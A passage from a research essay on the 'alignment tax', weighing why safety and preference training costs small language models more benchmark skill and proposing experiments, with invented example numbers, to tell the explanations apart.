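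The multiple-choice format tends to lower small models' scores, but it is a less certain source of bias in the tax. If Bai and colleagues used the format both before and after RLHF, much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The format would distort the tax only if RLHF changed how well a model handles it, or if the format pushed the small models' scores down to chance, which would make their tax look too small.

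A benchmark's format can affect scores more than the treatment under study does. The official version of Lambada is all in lower case, with odd spacing and punctuation. Askell and colleagues found that switching between versions of Lambada changed accuracy much more than their prompt did.

### Averages over benchmarks

Averaging adds another complication, because benchmarks differ in how far a score can fall. Of the seven in Bai and colleagues' average, five are multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives about 25 percent. The other two, Lambada and TriviaQA, require the model to produce the answer, so the score can fall to almost zero. If a small model is already close to guessing on the multiple-choice tests, its score can fall much further only on Lambada and TriviaQA.

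Suppose a small model stays at 26 percent on five of the seven tests and at 5 percent on TriviaQA, but falls from 40 to 26 percent on Lambada. Its average tax is 14/7 = 2 points, all from Lambada, which is very sensitive to format. A large model might gain 3 points on six of the tests and lose 4 on TriviaQA. It would have an average bonus of 2 points, which would hide the loss of factual recall.

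To exclude these effects, a study must use the same questions before and after training and try several formats, including the conversational one used in alignment training. It should use only benchmarks on which even the smallest model starts well above chance, and report each one separately. It should express the loss both in points and as a share of how far the model scored above chance before training.

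## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Several explanations fit a tax that shrinks with model size, so an experiment has to change something for which they predict different results. In the table, "interference" means damage that occurs even when the network has room for both objectives, because features overlap or because pretraining has left the model fragile. The last column lists results that would come from how researchers ran the comparison.

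| Experiment | Spare capacity | Interference without a shortage | Elicitation | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, different pretraining lengths | Tax appears once the model is nearly full | Tax rises as the model becomes more fragile | Longer pretraining brings larger zero-shot gains | Tax follows the final learning rate, not the amount of text |
| Different sizes, same pretraining loss | Larger model has a lower tax | Larger model has a lower tax if it is wider | About the same tax | Larger model saw less text, which alone could lower its tax |
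| Random facts stored before alignment | Tax rises once the facts use up the free room | No change beyond the effect of extra training | No change | Extra training raises the tax, however few facts the model stores |
| Parameters added without new skill | Small model's tax falls | Tax falls only if the new parameters reduce overlap | No change | Tax falls because researchers froze the old weights |
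| Parameters pruned without loss of skill | Tax appears or rises | Tax rises only if overlap or fragility does | No change | Pruning damaged skills that the tests missed |
| Alignment with and without replay | Replay can't save a full model's skills at the same reward | Replay removes most of the tax at every size | Zero-shot gains remain | Replay only slows alignment down |
| Few-shot prompts or brief retraining | Skills stay lost, or return at the expense of alignment | Skills return quickly and alignment stays | Few-shot prompts remove the large models' advantage | A familiar answer format restores the score |
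| Tax on each task against width | Tax disappears above some width | Tax falls gradually, or levels off for related tasks | Gains grow on skills that plain prompts miss | Trend follows starting scores or learning rates |

### Filling up a model

Changing the length of pretraining is the simplest way to change how full a model is, but it also changes what the model knows and how fragile it is. Starting alignment gradually would help separate fullness from fragility, as it did for OLMo-1B. Springer and colleagues leave open how the optimizer, the pretraining data and the training objective affect the damage from overtraining, so researchers should repeat the test in more than one model family.

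Marek and colleagues compared sizes at equal pretraining loss, using English and Spanish. In such a comparison, the larger model is also less overtrained, so a lower tax in that model would fit both spare capacity and fragility.

Random facts avoid this problem because they take up a known number of bits and teach no skill that a benchmark tests. At 2 bits per parameter, a 100M model holds about 200 million bits. Filling half of that with the random strings of Morris and colleagues, at 704 bits each, would take about 142,000 strings, or 9 million tokens per pass. The fictional biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li carry about 52 bits each, including the name, so filling the same space would take 1.9 million biographies, or 97 million tokens per pass if each had 50 tokens. Since a model may need hundreds of passes, training on the strings would take much less compute, though they are less like ordinary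 text.

One experiment would fill a model's spare capacity by training it to memorize strings, with pretraining text mixed in to protect its skills. A control model would train for the same number of steps on only 1 percent as many strings, without filling up. If the alignment tax is higher in the first model, lack of spare capacity contributes to the tax.

Researchers could also use the strings to measure how much alignment displaces. Suppose they use DPO to train the model on 100,000 human preference labels for pairs of its own answers. The labels carry at most 100,000 bits, about as much as 142 strings. If a full model forgot roughly that many strings, displacement could explain the loss, but if it forgot 50,000, nearly all the damage would need another explanation. If the model forgot strings but kept every skill the benchmarks test, displacement would be real but would not cause the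 alignment tax.

### Adding and removing parameters

The opposite approach is to give a small model more room without teaching it anything. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, do this by enlarging a network's MLPs, the blocks that process each token's vector separately. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, typically sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result, Y, by a second matrix W₂. The researchers duplicate W₁ and W₂ and halve both copies of W₂. The output stays the same:

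Y × ½W₂ + Y × ½W₂ = Y × W₂

They enlarged Gemma3-1B in this way, froze the original weights and trained only the new ones, which added about 60 percent to the model's size. The new tasks included translating English into French and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested old skills with WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test with two options per question. Ordinary fine-tuning on either task reduced WinoGrande accuracy to almost zero. The enlarged model kept nearly all of its accuracy and learned the new tasks about as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned model. They found the same with a 4B model.

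This is much weaker support for spare capacity than it seems, because the enlarged model differed from the ordinary one in having both more parameters and frozen old weights. The comparison can't show which difference protected the old skill.

The ordinary model's collapse to a score near zero is also suspicious, because guessing on a two-option test gives about 50 percent. The score suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form. All the experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, which is 20 to 200 times the typical rates that Szep and colleagues give for supervised fine-tuning. At a typical rate, ordinary fine-tuning might have done far less damage.

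A variant used for mathematics problems suggests that freezing matters more than extra capacity. It trained both copies of W₁ and froze all of W₂. The two copies start identical and feed into identical halves of W₂, so they receive identical gradients and should stay identical unless rounding errors or other noise separate them. If they stay identical, the enlarged network can learn nothing that the original couldn't learn with its W₂ frozen. Yet this variant learned mathematics better than the one that trained only new weights, and it largely kept its WinoGrande score.

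Adila and colleagues also added new layers whose weights started at zero. The model forgot more as they added more layers, even with the original weights frozen. Removing the new layers would have restored the old skill because the original weights were unchanged. The skill was therefore suppressed rather than displaced, in a network with plenty of extra parameters.

A better version of the experiment would align a small model and an enlarged copy of it, each once with all weights trainable and once with half of them frozen. Adding a little noise to the enlarged model would let its duplicated parts diverge. If spare capacity lowers the tax, the enlarged model should have a lower tax than the original even when every weight is trainable. If only freezing lowers the tax, the added capacity did not help.

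This method enlarges the hidden layer of each MLP but not the network's width, so it adds storage without giving features more room in the vectors that pass between layers. A negative result would therefore be evidence against the storage-shortage explanation, but not against the explanation that features are crowded in those vectors.

Researchers have combined pruning with alignment, but not to test spare capacity. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) prunes neurons of a 2B model during DPO to make its safety training more robust, and uses random neurons as a control. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) prunes 7B and 14B models after alignment and measures how toxic their answers become. To test spare capacity, researchers would have to prune the model, check that its old skills are intact, and then align it.

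### Replay and recovery

Researchers could vary the strength of replay at each model size and plot the reward gained against the skill lost. A model with spare capacity should reach the target reward with almost no loss at some strength, while a model without it would have to trade one for the other at every strength. OpenAI's experiments with the pretraining mix come close to this test, but they did not compare the sizes at equal reward. Repeating them with several values of γ, which sets the strength of the mix, could show why the mix lowered the 1.3B model's TruthfulQA score so much. If some value preserved both the old skills and the truthfulness gained in training, the model had room for both.

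Few-shot prompts and brief retraining take little extra work, because researchers can use them on models from any of the other experiments. Random strings suit tests of whether alignment displaced or only suppressed what a model knew, because retraining on some strings gives the model no information about the rest. The researchers must also check that the reward does not fall as the model recovers the strings.

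### The tax on each task as width grows

Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against width, but the theory also allows a stricter test. Before alignment, researchers can estimate the safety direction and the direction of each skill, then use the squared cosine between them to predict which tasks alignment will affect most. If the prediction fails, a tax that falls with width is not good evidence for the theory.

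The test also depends on safety having its own direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes this, and its findings also hold for a 1B Llama model trained on safety preferences with DPO.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims to have evidence that width causes the alignment tax. The study covers 63 base models from 16 families. In eight Pythia models, HellaSwag scores rise with size while TruthfulQA scores fall, and Amin calls this negative correlation (−0.989) an alignment tax. When Amin divides both scores by the model's width relative to 512, the correlation becomes +0.963. The sign also changes in the four other families tested, and Amin concludes that the tax comes from a bottleneck in narrow models.

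The division would produce this result even if width had no effect on either score. Take four models with invented scores:

| Width | Test A | Test B | A after division | B after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 2,048 | 50 | 23 | 12.5 | 5.75 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 22 | 7.5 | 2.75 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. After division the correlation is +0.99, but only because the denominator grows eightfold while the scores change much less, so both columns fall with width. Amin concedes that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious correlation.

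Amin offers independent support by comparing the internal states of Pythia models on reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts. In the 1B model, the similarity between the two sets of states drops from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output projection, the step that turns the internal state into token probabilities. A wider projection raises it to 0.805. But the ordinary projection increases the similarity at 410M and 2.8B. If narrowness were the problem, the 410M model should suffer most. Amin explains this by placing the 1B model in a transition between two regimes, which makes the result harder to generalize.

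The larger problem is that Amin's main comparison involves no alignment training, so when a base model scores lower on TruthfulQA than a smaller one, alignment can't be the cause. To test whether width causes the tax, researchers would need to align models with the same number of parameters but different widths, and compare each model's undivided scores before and after alignment.

### A worked design

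The following design combines several of these tests, using invented numbers. Researchers pretrain models with 100M and 1B parameters on 20 tokens per parameter ("short") and 2,000 ("long"). Suppose each parameter holds 2 bits, short pretraining leaves half of a model's capacity free, and long pretraining leaves 1 percent free.

| Model | Total capacity | Free after short pretraining | Free after long pretraining |
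|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 200 million bits | 100 million bits | 2 million bits |
| 1B | 2 billion bits | 1 billion bits | 20 million bits |

If alignment needs 10 million bits, only the small model with long pretraining has too little room. The researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They check that this model really is nearly full by testing whether it can learn some Spanish, with replay, without getting worse at English.
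2. They align all four models with the same data and the same reward model, and save checkpoints along the way.
3. They compare the checkpoints at which each model first reaches a chosen reward, and record the KL divergence there.
4. They test each model before and after alignment, zero-shot and few-shot.
5. They repeat the alignment with replay.

Huang and colleagues' artificial comparison and addition tasks, mixed into pretraining, might be easy enough for even the smallest model to score well above chance.

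The table shows the tax that each account predicts, in points, with zero-shot first and few-shot second. Each prediction assumes that the account is the whole explanation and that the models were trained without replay.

| Account | Small, short | Small, long | Large, short | Large, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 0 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Fragility from long pretraining | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
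| Crowding in narrow networks | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Elicitation, with the same loss in all models | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 | −2 / 4 |
| Unequal alignment, now corrected | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Spare capacity is the only one of these accounts under which long pretraining raises the few-shot tax more in the small model than in the large one. The researchers can measure this as

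extra effect in the small model = (small long − small short) − (large long − large short)

The predicted few-shot result is 8 under spare capacity and 0 under the other accounts. A real result would probably be a mixture. The result could also be positive because long pretraining makes small models especially fragile. The design includes replay to check for this, because replay can repair accidental damage but can't create room in a full network.

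Two results would refute spare capacity as the explanation. In the first, the small model's tax is 6 points after short pretraining and no higher after long pretraining. The model with short pretraining had ten times the room that alignment needed, so a lack of room could not explain its tax. In the second, the small model's tax is 8 points after long pretraining but disappears with replay at the same reward. If the model can keep its skills and reach that reward, it had enough room for both.

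If that model showed no tax, the result would be harder to interpret. Alignment may have needed less than 2 million bits, or it may have displaced memorized details that the tests didn't cover. Adding random strings to the pretraining data would help tell these two possibilities apart.

The researchers would need many test questions. A score near 50 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The extra effect combines eight scores, so its standard error is about 4.5 points if their errors are independent. The researchers could easily miss an effect of 8 points. With 10,000 questions, the extra effect's standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Repeated runs will also differ by chance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports average losses of 2 to 4 points from a method that begins alignment during pretraining, but gives no estimate of how much runs vary, because repeating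 the pretraining cost too much.

To compare the models fairly, the researchers should tune each one separately rather than use the same settings for all, and should try several strengths of alignment. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports that the best settings for 7B and 8B models can be very different from those for smaller models. The best training method may also depend on size, according to *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026). *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that even at one size, capability can fall and rise again as researchers change the DPO setting that controls how far a model may move from its starting point.

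### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to change a model's spare capacity without changing its skills and then train it on human preferences or safety. Some studies have part of this design. Springer and colleagues varied the length of pretraining and used helpfulness and harmlessness data, but only for supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) used preference training to raise the safety score of Falcon 11B from 57.6 to 99.9 percent. The model got worse at mathematics, but the study tested only one model size.

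Canale's preregistered study is the most systematic comparison of sizes. It measured how many training examples it takes to correct a fault in a model. Canale took Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B and trained LoRA adapters of the same rank on each. The faults included false answers, agreement with the user's stated view, and answers that express risky dispositions such as seeking power. A correction counted only if accuracy on MMLU stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

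According to the fitted trends, a model ten times as large needed about 9 percent as many examples to correct false answers and 30 percent as many to correct risky dispositions. The trend for agreement with the user was unclear.

The smallest model was the only one that lost accuracy on MMLU during the corrections. It met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions. Among the newer Qwen3 models, the smallest, with 0.6B parameters, met neither target in any run. The training recipe was the same at every size, and spare capacity predicts this pattern.

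However, the study was not designed to explain the pattern, and Canale states that it does not test whether corrections consume capability. Training stopped once a model reached its target, so a small model that kept missing it trained for longer and had more opportunity to forget. Every model also had the same learning rate, although the adapter made up almost 2 percent of the 0.5B model's parameters and only 0.3 percent of the 72B model's. The small models also had to reduce their false answers by more, because the target rate was 10 percent and the smallest model started at 53 percent, compared with 12 percent for the largest. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own rate, the advantage of size shrank considerably.

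Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. The two corrections evidently share something, so learning both may take less capacity than the sum of what each takes alone.

With a few changes, the same setup could test replay. Canale's framework includes the capability lost at a fixed level of safety as a possible measure, though the experiments didn't use it. Researchers could train models of every size to the same safety target, with and without replay, and compare how much capability they lose across a wide range of skills. Canale's whole project cost about $360 in computing, so a small group could afford such a study.

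### What open models allow

OLMo's public checkpoints provide three of the four models in a design like the one above. The original 7B model was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 360 per parameter. An early checkpoint of the 1B model, at about 360 billion tokens, matches that ratio, and the final 1B checkpoint is far more overtrained. The missing model is a 7B model with as many tokens per parameter as the final 1B checkpoint, which would require training on about 21 trillion tokens. Without it, a high tax in the final 1B checkpoint could come from either fullness or fragility. The learning rate was also higher at the early 1B checkpoint than at the final one.

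Pythia is better for plotting the tax against width. Its models range from 70M to 12B parameters, and the developers trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The final 70M model had about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model only 25. Researchers could compare all sizes at about 25 tokens per parameter by using earlier checkpoints of the smaller models. But the smallest models would score near chance on many tests, and probably none of the models would have run out of capacity. If the tax fell with width, that would point to crowding, but a flat tax would not show what happens in overtrained models.

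Experiments with growth, pruning, replay and recovery need only one or two small open models. Replay can show that a model had room for both objectives, but not why ordinary training didn't use it. Brief retraining can show that a skill was still in the weights, but if the skill doesn't return, the model could have been short of room, or an update could have overwritten the skill even though there was room. A test with random strings could help tell these two causes apart in a model of 100M parameters. Extending the test to models with billions of parameters would take a lot of compute, because the number of strings has to grow with the model's capacity.

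Some open models also come with a checkpoint from each stage of alignment, which would show where the loss occurs. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that such releases are rare and names OLMo, at 7B and 13B, as an exception. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses OLMo-2's checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a separate set of models that includes reinforcement learning. Researchers could use such checkpoints to find out whether demonstrations or preferences cause most of the tax. This would help test the storage argument, since demonstrations carry far more information than preference labels. But 7B and 13B are too close together to show much about size, and neither is obviously small enough to run short of capacity.
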